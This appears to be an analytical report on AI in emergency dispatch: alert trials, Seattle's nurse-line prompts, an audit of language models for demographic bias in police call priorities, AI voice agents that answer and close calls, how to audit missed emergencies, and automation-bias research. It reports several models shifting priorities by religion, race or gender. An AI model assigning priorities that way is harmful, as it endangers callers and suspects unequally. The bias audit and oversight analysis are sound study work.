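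Spangler and colleagues see a need to build trust in such tools, and note that poor compliance was also given as the explanation for the Copenhagen result. The two tasks also differed in ways that may matter as much as trust. The Swedish dispatcher asked for the comparison when they had to choose which patient to prioritise, and following it took no extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, the alert came up during a call without the dispatcher asking for it, and acting on it meant sending two vehicles.

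With the score, the median time from the comparison to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. This may be because a hard choice became easier, or because dispatchers and nurses discussed the patients less. The trial does not distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how carefully people checked.

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, September 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021 and found only two randomised trials, whose descriptions match those from Copenhagen and Sweden. It rated one at high risk of bias and the other as raising some concerns. None of the 11 studies that developed a model tested it on independent data, such as calls from another place. Nor did any examine calibration, meaning whether an event that the model rates at 30% happens about 30% of the time.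 Without this information, an agency that sets a threshold of 30% does not know how likely an event at that threshold is.

### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

Seattle uses alerts to lower the level of response to some calls. Software from Corti, a Danish company, monitors every 911 medical call to the city's fire department. Since December 2023 it has prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas, as Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. The nurses can give advice, arrange virtual care, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. Michael Sayre, the fire department's medical director, co-authored the Copenhagen trial.

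Nurse-line prompts need a different threshold from cardiac arrest alerts. A false cardiac arrest alert can send an ambulance unnecessarily, but a false nurse-line prompt can delay an ambulance for somebody who needs one. An agency worried about under-triage would therefore set a high threshold for nurse-line prompts and accept that some callers with minor problems will still get an ambulance.

Some callers have waited hours for ambulances ordered by the nurses. In 2022, the department exempted these ambulances from the arrival times it otherwise requires of its contractor, American Medical Response, and the city stopped tracking them.

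A 2024 Corti press release quoted Sayre as crediting the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026, a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%. Either figure shows only that more callers were sent there. The additional callers could be people with sprained ankles who would otherwise have tied up ambulances, or they could include patients who needed one. The rise may also have other causes, because the figure compares two periods without a control group.

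To find out, the department would have to follow the transferred callers and record how many turned out to be seriously ill and how long they waited for an ambulance. In May, the department had no measures to share that would show whether the AI was improving outcomes, and officials could not explain to Beekman how they judged the AI's success.

Sayre had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently. According to the report of a 2025 symposium where he spoke, this did not happen, so whether a caller is sent to the nurse line probably still depends partly on which dispatcher answers. He still said that the system had proved it could work and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. The rise in transfers suggests that prompts can change what dispatchers do, but it is weak support for using them on sicker patients.

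The department emphasises that the dispatcher makes the final decision and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt, which removes one pressure to agree. Publishing the override rate, the share of prompts that dispatchers reject, would show how much they use that freedom. Comparing the rate between dispatchers might explain the inconsistency.

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022 after the fire department transferred her to the nurse line. She called 911 back several times and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and American Medical Response, and the company settled in summer 2026. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the use of Corti's software contributed to "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". Hogan's call came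 at least 11 months before the live prompts began, so the prompts cannot have caused her transfer. Her case does show what could happen to a caller whom a prompt wrongly sends to the nurse line.

City councillors questioned fire officials about the system in September 2026. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins said the software can put a message on the screen in response to the caller's words, pace and tone, according to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Scoggins repeated that the decision rests with the dispatcher, but KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a gap in oversight after the transfer. Councillor Bob Kettle wants the city to track the waits and consider time limits. That would need the agreement of American Medical Response, which signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

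Eight days before the hearing, the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) examined another Corti product, an app that transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. Paramedics tell patients about the app, and patients can refuse it. The assessment does not cover the prompts on 911 calls, which the department had not told callers about.

In November, it emerged that a city technology officer had warned the department in 2019 about using AI on these calls. She wrote in a memo that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). She also recommended precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but little was apparently done about them, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Experts have called on the city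 to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. The University of Washington is evaluating the system but has not released results or a timetable, and the mayor's office has promised an update on all the city's uses of AI in early 2027, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary produced partly with AI.

### Testing language models for bias in police dispatch

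Researchers have not published a test of Seattle's software for the kinds of bias that the memo described. The closest evidence concerns general-purpose language models and police calls. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave invented call transcripts to eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They told each model to consider only the incident and give each call a priority from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response).

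The researchers wrote 15 pairs of transcripts, five each for religious appearance, gender and race. The two versions in a pair described the same incident and differed in one detail. For example, a caller reported that a man had left a backpack at a subway station and walked away quickly, and one version added a sign that he was Muslim, such as Islamic dress. For race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no description. For gender, the person in a particular role was a woman in one version and a man in the other.

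Each model classified both versions 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, with small variations in how the caller began and ended. That makes 15 × 2 × 11 × 2 × 30 = 19,800 classifications. The researchers measured bias as the average priority for one version minus the average for the other, and compared sizes by ignoring whether the difference was positive or negative.

In the six pairs that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the average difference was only 0.015 of a priority level. In the other nine, where the right priority was less obvious, it was 0.207, equivalent to about one call in five moving by one level. The shifts were concentrated in certain models and scenarios. Differences of half a level or more occurred in 34 of the 198 combinations of model, language and ambiguous scenario, and in none of the combinations with a violent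 scenario.

| Detail that varied | Both languages | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.193 | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.117 | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.055 |

An agency that tested a model only in English would have found about half the gender bias that the model showed in Mandarin. Comparing the overall averages for the two languages would not have revealed this difference, because they were almost identical (0.133 and 0.128).

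The direction of the bias also varied. Signs that the man with the backpack was Muslim raised the call's priority by an average of 0.385 in English. Such signs lowered the priority by 0.233 when the man was loitering near a monument, mostly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered that call's priority by 1.667 levels in English and two levels in Mandarin. When a caller reported being followed home at night, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority by an average of 0.220 in English.

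These shifts in priority would harm different people. Raising a call's priority could send armed police rushing towards a man who forgot his bag, while lowering it could make a frightened caller wait longer.

The models' averages also varied widely, from 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 second highest at 0.221. Several of the developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is of limited use to a buyer. The spread is more useful, because it means the choice of model matters and an agency has to test the one it intends to buy.

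The audit is a limited guide to a working control room. It used five short scenarios for each kind of detail, and each model had to answer in one word without asking the caller anything. It did not include a dispatcher, who might have corrected the priority or made it worse. People also find such calls difficult to classify. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which the classification was accurate for 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of others.

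A dispatcher who has to approve such a priority would struggle to notice this bias. The models showed almost no bias on clear calls, where she can see that a suggestion is wrong. On an ambiguous call, several priorities look reasonable, and she never sees what the software would have suggested for the same incident with a different suspect. An agency can make that comparison by running paired transcripts through the software before buying it, and the researchers have published their scenarios and code for this purpose. To test the effect of accents, the agency would need recordings of different people speaking the same script, because transcripts don't capture accents.

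## AI that answers callers itself and decides which calls reach a person

When an AI voice agent answers the phone, nobody at the centre hears the caller unless the agent passes the call on. With an AI that only sends alerts, a dispatcher can still hear the caller even if no alert appears. If the voice agent mistakes an emergency for a noise complaint, no dispatcher is alerted and the log shows a noise complaint. Staff can find the mistake only by reviewing calls the agent has already handled.

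Most of these agents work on non-emergency lines, where callers sometimes report emergencies anyway. In New Orleans, one also answers some 911 calls.

### From the greeting to the end of the call

The Seattle company Aurelian makes Ava, the agent in Snohomish County, and supplies it to other centres too. In Saginaw County, Michigan, the public radio station WCMU (2025) rang the line and found that a recording first tells callers to hang up and dial 911 if they have an emergency. Callers therefore do the first piece of triage themselves, and anyone who stays on the line has either decided that the problem can wait or not taken in the message.

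Ava then asks questions. In a mock call for FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, a reporter complained about a car parked in a fire lane. Ava asked for a name and address, and whether the reporter wanted an officer to get in touch. After about three minutes, it ended the call by saying a dispatcher would review the report.

The software checks for signs of an emergency throughout the call. In an example from KIRO 7, a caller seems to be following a drunk driver, so Ava labels the call a potential emergency and tells the caller to stay on the line for a dispatcher or hang up and dial 911. Transferring a live call from an AI to a person is called a handover. According to Aurelian, the location and key statements Ava has collected carry over into Cora, its tool for dispatchers, so the caller doesn't have to start again. A misheard address would also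 carry over, so it seems wise for the dispatcher to ask for it again.

Ava also hands over a call if the county has excluded that type of call from AI or if Ava has difficulty understanding it, according to the *Aurelian Primer* (2024) by SNO911, the county's emergency centre, which sent it to police and fire agencies before the launch. Callers who ask for a person join the ordinary non-emergency queue and may have to wait.

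If a report needs a response, Ava sends the dispatchers a "card" with the details and a link to the transcript. A dispatcher who reads the card can still spot an emergency, though later than if they had taken the call. But many calls produce nothing for a person to read. Aurelian's *Refocusing on priorities by automating non-emergency calls*, about another centre in Washington State, says that dispatchers review only the fraction of calls that create a request for service, and that the AI resolves the rest. Arlington County, Virginia, uses an Amazon system that matches the caller's reason for calling to a list, offers to text a link to the right web page, and then hangs up. Arlington's operations manager, Kane, says in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* (a PSAP is an emergency call centre) that callers can opt out at several points.

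Bobbi is a text-chat assistant used by two English police forces, Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary. When someone types a high-risk word or phrase, such as one about stalking or sexual assault, Bobbi alerts a human supervisor and offers the person a live chat with an operator, so the supervisor is alerted even if the person declines. Salesforce, which supplies the software, says an operator who takes over receives a summary and the full transcript.

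### How the agent can miss an emergency

Accents and dialects are a risk because a speech recogniser can turn an unfamiliar pronunciation into a different, harmless word. The Home Office reports that it tested the new British 101 system to ensure that accents and phrasing did not affect its performance, and Cumbria Police (2026), one of the forces now using it, describes it as designed for a wide range of accents. Neither gives error rates for different groups of callers. A system may also transcribe a caller's words correctly but miss their meaning. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website, relays the example of a caller who refers to diabetes as "the sugar".

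The software may not pick up a caller's whispered words, and a transcript of the words it does pick up won't show that the caller was afraid to speak aloud. People miss whispered words too. Police1's *How this AI assistant can create situational clarity*, an article sponsored by a vendor, recounts a call from a young girl in Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1995. The call-taker never made out the word "shooting" and sent officers to an injured child. The officers found that the girl had been shot in the face and her three siblings were dead. A fair test of an agent would therefore play the same whispered calls to both the agent and human dispatchers.

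Callers who understate the danger are probably harder to identify. Suppose a woman calls to complain about the couple upstairs, who shouted for an hour and have now gone quiet. An agent could transcribe every word correctly and still file the call as a noise complaint. An experienced dispatcher might ask what she heard just before the shouting stopped.

Asking callers to confirm their reason for ringing, as the 101 system does, would not help here, because the woman would confirm "noise complaint". According to *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, the system also asks extra safeguarding questions when the reason falls into a broad category. Those questions could help her neighbour, but only if noise counts as such a category. In the pilots, the system diverted some calls, including noise complaints, to other agencies.

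An agent can also recognise an emergency and then lose the caller, because the handover may drop the line or the caller may hang up to dial 911 and not get through. The speed of a handover depends on which queue the call joins. In Snohomish, potential emergencies go to the 911 queue, where dispatchers answer about 98% of calls within 20 seconds. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office sends calls that its AI can't classify to a queue for a dispatcher. Those callers spent an average of 128 seconds on hold on one day in March 2026 (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*). A caller who is vague because they are frightened or confused could easily end up in that queue.

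An outage can be hard to notice. Aurelian says that when a centre switches to its agent, "the calls just stop ringing". A fault that stopped the agent from passing calls on would have the same effect. An agency can guard against this by placing an automatic test call every few minutes and sending all calls to dispatchers if a test call fails to arrive. It would also need enough dispatchers to take them, which is harder if it has planned its shifts around the agent.

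### What New Orleans confirmed

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs New Orleans' 911 service, has confirmed that an AI agent has answered some 911 calls since autumn 2023, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). In August 2026, the Shreveport Times reported that the city would use AI instead of a human to answer 911 calls, and several national outlets ran similar stories. Axios reports that OPCD denied replacing anyone and that the newspaper corrected its story.

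According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the AI agent answers a call only when someone has already reported a car crash, every operator is busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. If the caller says yes, the agent tells them that the centre knows about the crash, that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and that otherwise they may hang up.

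The rule is narrow and addresses a real problem. The centre's director, Karl Fasold, told WWL (*New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*) that each crash brings 20 or more calls, and somebody ringing about a heart attack has to wait behind them.

Even a narrow rule can send the wrong calls to the agent. The agent answered the first two calls about the Bourbon Street attack, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd on New Year's Day 2025, before routing them to a person. The system listed the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds, Fasold said in Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. The agent is supposed to answer only when somebody has already reported a crash nearby, so it is unclear why it took the first calls about a new incident. There may have been an earlier crash in the area, or the rule may have been looser at the time.

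The same article reports that the centre does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to an AI, although the voice is obviously artificial. OPCD says its compliance team has "heavily audited" the tool, but gives no count of the calls checked or the errors found. Fasold told Axios that the centre would never risk letting AI handle other 911 calls, because "someone could die". A written statement from OPCD is less absolute, ruling out other types of call only "until and unless we can ensure its functionality".

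### Shorter waits and freed staff

Without an agent, callers often spend a long time on hold. The Willamette Valley Communications Center in Oregon found that non-emergency callers were waiting up to 25 minutes, according to OPB's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026). Nobody hears callers on hold either, so an emergency among them can go unnoticed for that long. This is a good argument for an agent that answers at once, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

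Ava's first days in Snohomish support it. Ava launched during a severe storm in November 2024, when the non-emergency line received about 2,500 calls in 48 hours, three times the normal number. It transferred 149 of them, or about 6%, to dispatchers as potential emergencies. One came from a woman whose husband had a health condition and was stuck between floors in a chair lift. Without Ava, those callers would probably have waited in the same queue as people reporting power cuts. But FOX 13 Seattle does not report how many of the 149 were real emergencies, or whether anyone checked the other 2,350 or so for missed ones.

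There is little evidence that the agents shorten waits. San Diego's average wait of 128 seconds was 39% shorter than the 211 seconds recorded on the same day a year earlier, but two single days could differ for many reasons. Waits can also fall without an agent. Staffordshire Police in England cut its average answering time on 101 from 7.1 minutes to 3.3 in the year before it decided to try AI, according to eWeek's *How AI Is Reshaping Police Call Handling in the UK*.

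Snohomish is a better test of whether agents free dispatchers for emergencies, because SNO911's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives figures from before and after Ava launched on 18 November 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency calls | 206,118 | 191,839 | 74,540 |
| Calls listed under Aurelian's AI | 0 | 10,960 | 87,553 |
| 911 calls | 536,482 | 489,604 | 484,642 |
| 911 calls answered within 20 seconds | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |

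If the first row counts the calls that reached dispatchers, their non-emergency work fell by 61% between 2024 and 2025, a little less than the "up to 70% or more" that SNO911 advertises. Ava did not account for the whole drop, because the total of the first two rows also fell by a fifth. Fewer callers may have given up on hold and had to ring back.

Dispatchers did not answer 911 calls noticeably faster, however. The share answered within 20 seconds rose from 96.1% to 98.1%, but almost all of that improvement came before Ava, in a year when 911 calls fell by 9%. In July, the slowest month of both years, the share fell from 96.9% to 96.3%. There was little room to improve on 98%, and dispatchers may have benefited in ways this measure misses, such as having more time for each caller.

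The annual report lists 98,513 calls under Aurelian's AI up to the end of 2025, but officials told reporters in 2026 that Ava had handled more than 200,000. The larger number probably includes calls that Ava answered and then passed to a person. If so, Ava itself dealt with about 54% of the calls it answered in 2025 and passed the rest to dispatchers.

Other places have published less. In Sparks, Nevada, an agent called Desk Officer spent 50 hours handling about 1,500 calls in its first two weeks, a quarter of the non-emergency total, according to police department figures reported by the trade site Police1. That averages two minutes a call, but dispatchers might have taken more or less time over the same calls. Sparks plans to monitor whether the agent routes calls correctly. In New Orleans, Fasold estimates that AI saves at least two hours of call-takers' time a day.

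Salesforce reports that Bobbi has about 200 conversations a day and resolves 45% of them without a person. The forces estimate that this has saved 3,290 hours. If all of those hours were saved in Bobbi's first six months, that is about 12 minutes per resolved conversation, which seems long for questions about parking or abandoned vehicles. The estimate may include time saved by the online portal, where victims can ask for updates on their cases.

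Bobbi may also reach people who would not have rung. A 16-year-old boy used it while his father was making threats at home, because he couldn't risk anyone hearing him call 999. Bobbi offered him a live chat with an operator, who sent police. Salesforce says Bobbi has identified at least one serious offence every day since its launch, but the number it has missed is unknown.

The British government has invested £1.4 million in the 101 system and expects it to save police up to £8.5 million a year. If all the savings came from the four million calls a year meant for other organisations, that would be about £2 per call. The forecast doesn't include the cost of calls the system wrongly sends elsewhere.

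### How many closed calls to audit

To estimate how many emergencies an agent misses, an agency has to have people listen to a random sample of the calls the agent closed. Counts of diverted calls can't show this. The override rate can't either, because dispatchers can't overrule a decision on a call they never received.

Suppose a fraction p of closed calls were missed emergencies. The chance that n randomly chosen calls include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

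(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. After checking 3,000 calls with no misses, an agency can rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000, but not lower ones. The table applies the formula to an agent that closes 90,000 calls a year, close to the number listed under Aurelian's AI in Snohomish in 2025. It assumes three minutes of listening per call.

| Clean calls in the sample | Upper limit on the miss rate | Missed emergencies a year at that limit | Hours of listening |
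|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 900 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 150 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,500 |

A large centre could manage the number of checks in the middle row, but the number in the last row would take one person roughly a working year. A small service may have to check everything for a while. Bobbi closes about 90 conversations a day, so staff would need to read all of them for about 33 days to reach 3,000. If staff in Sparks had reviewed all 1,500 calls from the first two weeks and found no missed emergency, the upper limit on the rate of missed emergencies would have been 1 in 500.

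The formula works only if the auditors find no missed emergencies in the sample. Finding one in 3,000 calls would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every missed emergency. If they recognise only 80%, they need to check 3,750 calls and find none to reach the same limit of 1 in 1,000. They should listen to the recordings, because anything the agent misheard would also be wrong in its transcript.

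The miss rate for one group of callers can be much higher than the overall limit. If 3% of calls are in Vietnamese, a sample of 3,000 contains about 90 of them, and finding no misses in those 90 rules out only miss rates above about 1 in 30 for Vietnamese speakers. The agency would need a separate, larger sample of those calls. It could also search for suspicious calls, such as those where the caller hung up early or rang 911 soon afterwards. That would probably find more mistakes per hour, but the formula doesn't apply to calls chosen this way.

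A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 closed calls may also be worse than it sounds. Suppose 20 of 10,000 callers to a non-emergency line have an emergency, and the agent passes 10 of them to a person and closes every other call. Then 10 of the 9,990 closed calls are missed emergencies, or about 1 in 1,000, but the agent has missed half of the callers who had an emergency.

Test calls directly measure the share of emergencies that an agent misses. Sparks tested its agent's rules with these calls for four months before the launch, but Police1 gives no pass rate. If testers placed 100 calls about invented emergencies, some whispered and some understated, and all 100 reached a dispatcher, the same formula would put the upper limit on the share missed at about 3%. This limit would apply only to emergencies like the ones the testers had thought of.

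## Why reviewers accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones

Even when a person reviews a case, they may approve the machine's mistake. In Queensland, Australia, AI picks out camera images that may show an offence, and an authorised member of the state's revenue office then decides whether the driver broke the law. In March 2024, a factory worker there received a fine of A$1,161 and four demerit points for driving with a phone on his lap, although the two photographs on the notice showed the phone in a windscreen mount, where the law allows it. Mulach, in *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?*, reports that the office withdrew the fine after the website CarExpert looked into it.

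The photographs that cleared the driver were on the notice, so a lack of evidence can't be why the reviewer approved it. Nobody has explained the approval, and one case can't show how often reviewers make this mistake.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as the Queensland reviewer did. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a dispatcher might hear "breathing funny" and not think of cardiac arrest because no alert has appeared. People also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, when they ignore a correct suggestion.

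### The flight simulator experiment

The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues measured both forms of automation bias in an experiment they published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students watched gauges and a map on a screen while using a joystick to follow a moving target. Half had an aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

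Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%). The other students received no instructions, so the 65% has no comparison group and may include some ordinary slips.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who worked alone. An agency that looked only at these totals would not notice that the aid had introduced mistakes unaided students almost never made.

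The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, so blind trust does not explain the result. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

Pilots have made the same kind of error as students earning course credit, who have little reason to be careful. In a simulated flight, researchers showed pilots a false engine-fire message after reminding them of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all of them shut down an engine. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

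In another simulator study, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Susan Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" signs they had expected but that were not there. A reviewer who says that the photograph clearly showed a phone on the driver's lap may therefore be sincerely mistaken, so asking reviewers whether they checked a draft is a poor way to find out whether they did.

### Why a wrong draft is easy to accept

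Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can lead agencies to the wrong remedy. Managers tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every reason a person might miss an error. A reviewer may miss an error in a draft notice because they leave filled-in fields alone, start from the machine's answer, want to save effort or want to avoid blame.

A filled-in field works as a default, the outcome people get if they do nothing. Experiments with pre-filled tax forms show how strong the effect of a default can be. In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw gave 554 British taxpayers an invented person's finances and asked them to complete that person's tax return online. Participants kept the money left after tax and any fines. Some received a blank form, while others received one with the self-employment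 income already filled in with a figure that was correct, too high or too low.

A correct pre-filled figure raised the share of people who entered the right amount in that field from 75% on the blank form to 99%. But when the figure was too high, 40% of participants (35 people) declared too much, which almost nobody did on the blank form. Of those 35, 28 had left the pre-filled figure unchanged. Accepting it cost them a little over £5, when participants earned about £30 on average. The correct amounts were in the profile they were working from.

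Pre-filled figures that were too low are harder to interpret, because accepting them saved the participants money. Of the 43 people who under-declared on a form with such a figure, only 15 accepted it and were honest everywhere else. The rest changed other entries to their own advantage or altered the pre-filled one. An officer reviewing a penalty notice gains nothing from a wrong amount, so the forms with figures that were too high are the better comparison.

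Another experiment, by Wilco van Dijk and colleagues, also found that a wrong figure can be worse than none. People reported correctly most often on correctly pre-filled tax returns, less often on blank ones, and least often on wrongly pre-filled ones, according to NIAS's *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*. This is a reason for agencies to have an AI agent leave a field blank when it is unsure.

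Pre-filling also affects what people leave out. Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2016), in *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance*, studied real returns in Finland. People who received partly pre-filled returns claimed more of the deductions already on the form, but they claimed fewer other deductions and reported less of the income they had to enter themselves. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* describes two American experiments in which people reported less income on pre-filled returns that left out undocumented income, such as cash tips, than on returns they completed themselves. They reported more when the return included an estimate of that income. Taxpayers can have a motive to omit tips, but reviewers probably also focus on what the form already contains. That would make it harder to spot that the restaurant's draft notice doesn't mention the waiters clearing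 the exit.

Anchoring is the tendency for a first answer to pull later judgements towards it. It differs from a default in that the reviewer does look at the evidence. A reviewer who has just read "phone on lap" may look carefully at the photograph and mistake a dark fold in the driver's trousers for a phone.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. The experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct judgement in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments.

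Those experts had already committed to an estimate, which may have helped them resist the AI's. An officer who opens a finished draft sees the agent's answer before forming her own. The 7% rate may therefore be too low for drafted notices, although tumour cells are much harder to judge than a phone on a windscreen.

Checking also takes effort, and Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. Even a tiny obstacle may discourage people from correcting a figure. In one version of the tax form with a figure that was too low, people had to tick a box before they could edit the figure, and tick it again to confirm the change. Fewer people declared the right amount on this version than on the same form without the box. The P value was .049, only just within the usual limit, but the result suggests that people will leave more errors in a form when accepting takes one click and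 correcting takes several.

Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to accept suggestions. An officer who approves a wrong draft can point out that the software made the same mistake, but if she rejects a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. A dispatcher who lowers a priority that the software suggested is in a similar position if the patient gets worse.

The experiments offer only indirect evidence for this. In Skitka's study, students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But a correlation can't show which came first, and the students did not face disciplinary hearings for their mistakes. In another Skitka experiment, with 144 students, having a second person watch the same gauges did not reduce either kind of error, possibly because people make less effort when they share a task. An agency should therefore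 not assume that a notice signed by two reviewers has been checked twice as carefully.

### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

A simple model shows how these costs interact with the agent's accuracy. A reviewer who follows incentives checks a draft only when:

chance of error × loss the reviewer bears from a missed error × chance that checking finds it > cost of checking

Suppose comparing a draft notice with the footage takes an officer two minutes and finds 80% of errors. If a wrong notice is discovered after it is sent, the officer spends five hours explaining and redoing it. Only one in five is discovered, because many people just pay, so the officer loses an average of one hour for each missed error.

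If 5% of drafts are wrong, a check saves the officer an average of 0.05 × 60 × 0.8 = 2.4 minutes. That is more than the two minutes a check takes, so the officer checks. The supplier then improves the agent until only 2% of drafts are wrong. A check now saves 0.02 × 60 × 0.8 = 0.96 minutes, less than half the time it takes, so the officer stops checking.

| For 10,000 drafts | Original agent | Improved agent |
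|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Average time a check saves the officer | 2.4 minutes | 0.96 minutes |
| Time a check takes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Does the officer check? | Yes | No |
| Wrong drafts | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong notices approved | 100 | 200 |

The improved agent makes fewer than half as many errors, but twice as many wrong notices go out because the officer stops checking when the error rate drops below 2 ÷ (60 × 0.8), or about 4.2%. The error rate would have to fall to 1% to bring the number of wrong notices back to its original level. An improvement from 10% to 5% would not have caused this problem, because the officer would have kept checking.

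The calculation so far leaves out the driver's loss. Suppose a wrong notice causes the driver a loss equivalent to ten hours, counting money, time and worry. Adding the officer's hour makes a total loss of 660 minutes. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a two-minute check prevents an average of 0.02 × 660 × 0.8 ≈ 10.6 minutes of loss. That is about five times as long as the check takes, but nearly all of the benefit goes to drivers the officer doesn't know. At any error rate between about 0.4% and 4.2%, an officer who considers only her own loss will skip checks that are worth making.

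Making it harder to reject a draft has a similar effect. If the officer must spend 15 minutes writing up each rejection, finding an error saves her 45 minutes instead of 60. Checking one of the original agent's drafts then saves only 0.05 × 45 × 0.8 = 1.8 minutes on average, so she stops checking those too. A manager who requires write-ups to discourage careless rejections might therefore also discourage officers from looking for errors.

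The model can also explain some under-reliance. The Copenhagen dispatchers, for example, had little to gain from checking alerts that were mostly false.

Real reviewers don't do this calculation. They rarely know the error rate, and they can glance at a draft instead of choosing between a full check and none. Many also care about the driver, so they lose more from a missed error even if no manager hears of it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The model predicts an effect, so either the pilots had too little to lose in a simulator or a sense of responsibility is hard to impose.

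### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Skitka's aid could only provide the students with instructions, but a language model also produces reasons, which might help reviewers spot a wrong answer or make them more likely to accept it. The best recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given professionals bad advice.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive suggestions without errors and others to receive suggestions in which they had planted clinically significant errors. The trial took place in Pakistan from June to August 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained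 Physicians*.

About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received good advice, even though they had taken the course and were free to ignore the advice. Part of the gap may come from good advice raising scores. A third group with no AI would have shown whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than working alone.

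*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared the same physicians' answers before and after they saw AI advice. 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

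The same physicians trusted CORA too much in some cases and too little in others. In 48 cases, the physician had the right answer and CORA offered a wrong one, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. In 171 cases, the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not take CORA's answer. If an agency urged its staff to be more sceptical, they might accept fewer wrong suggestions but also reject more right ones.

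Whether the sources seemed to back CORA's answer made a large difference. The physicians had to judge this for each source.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

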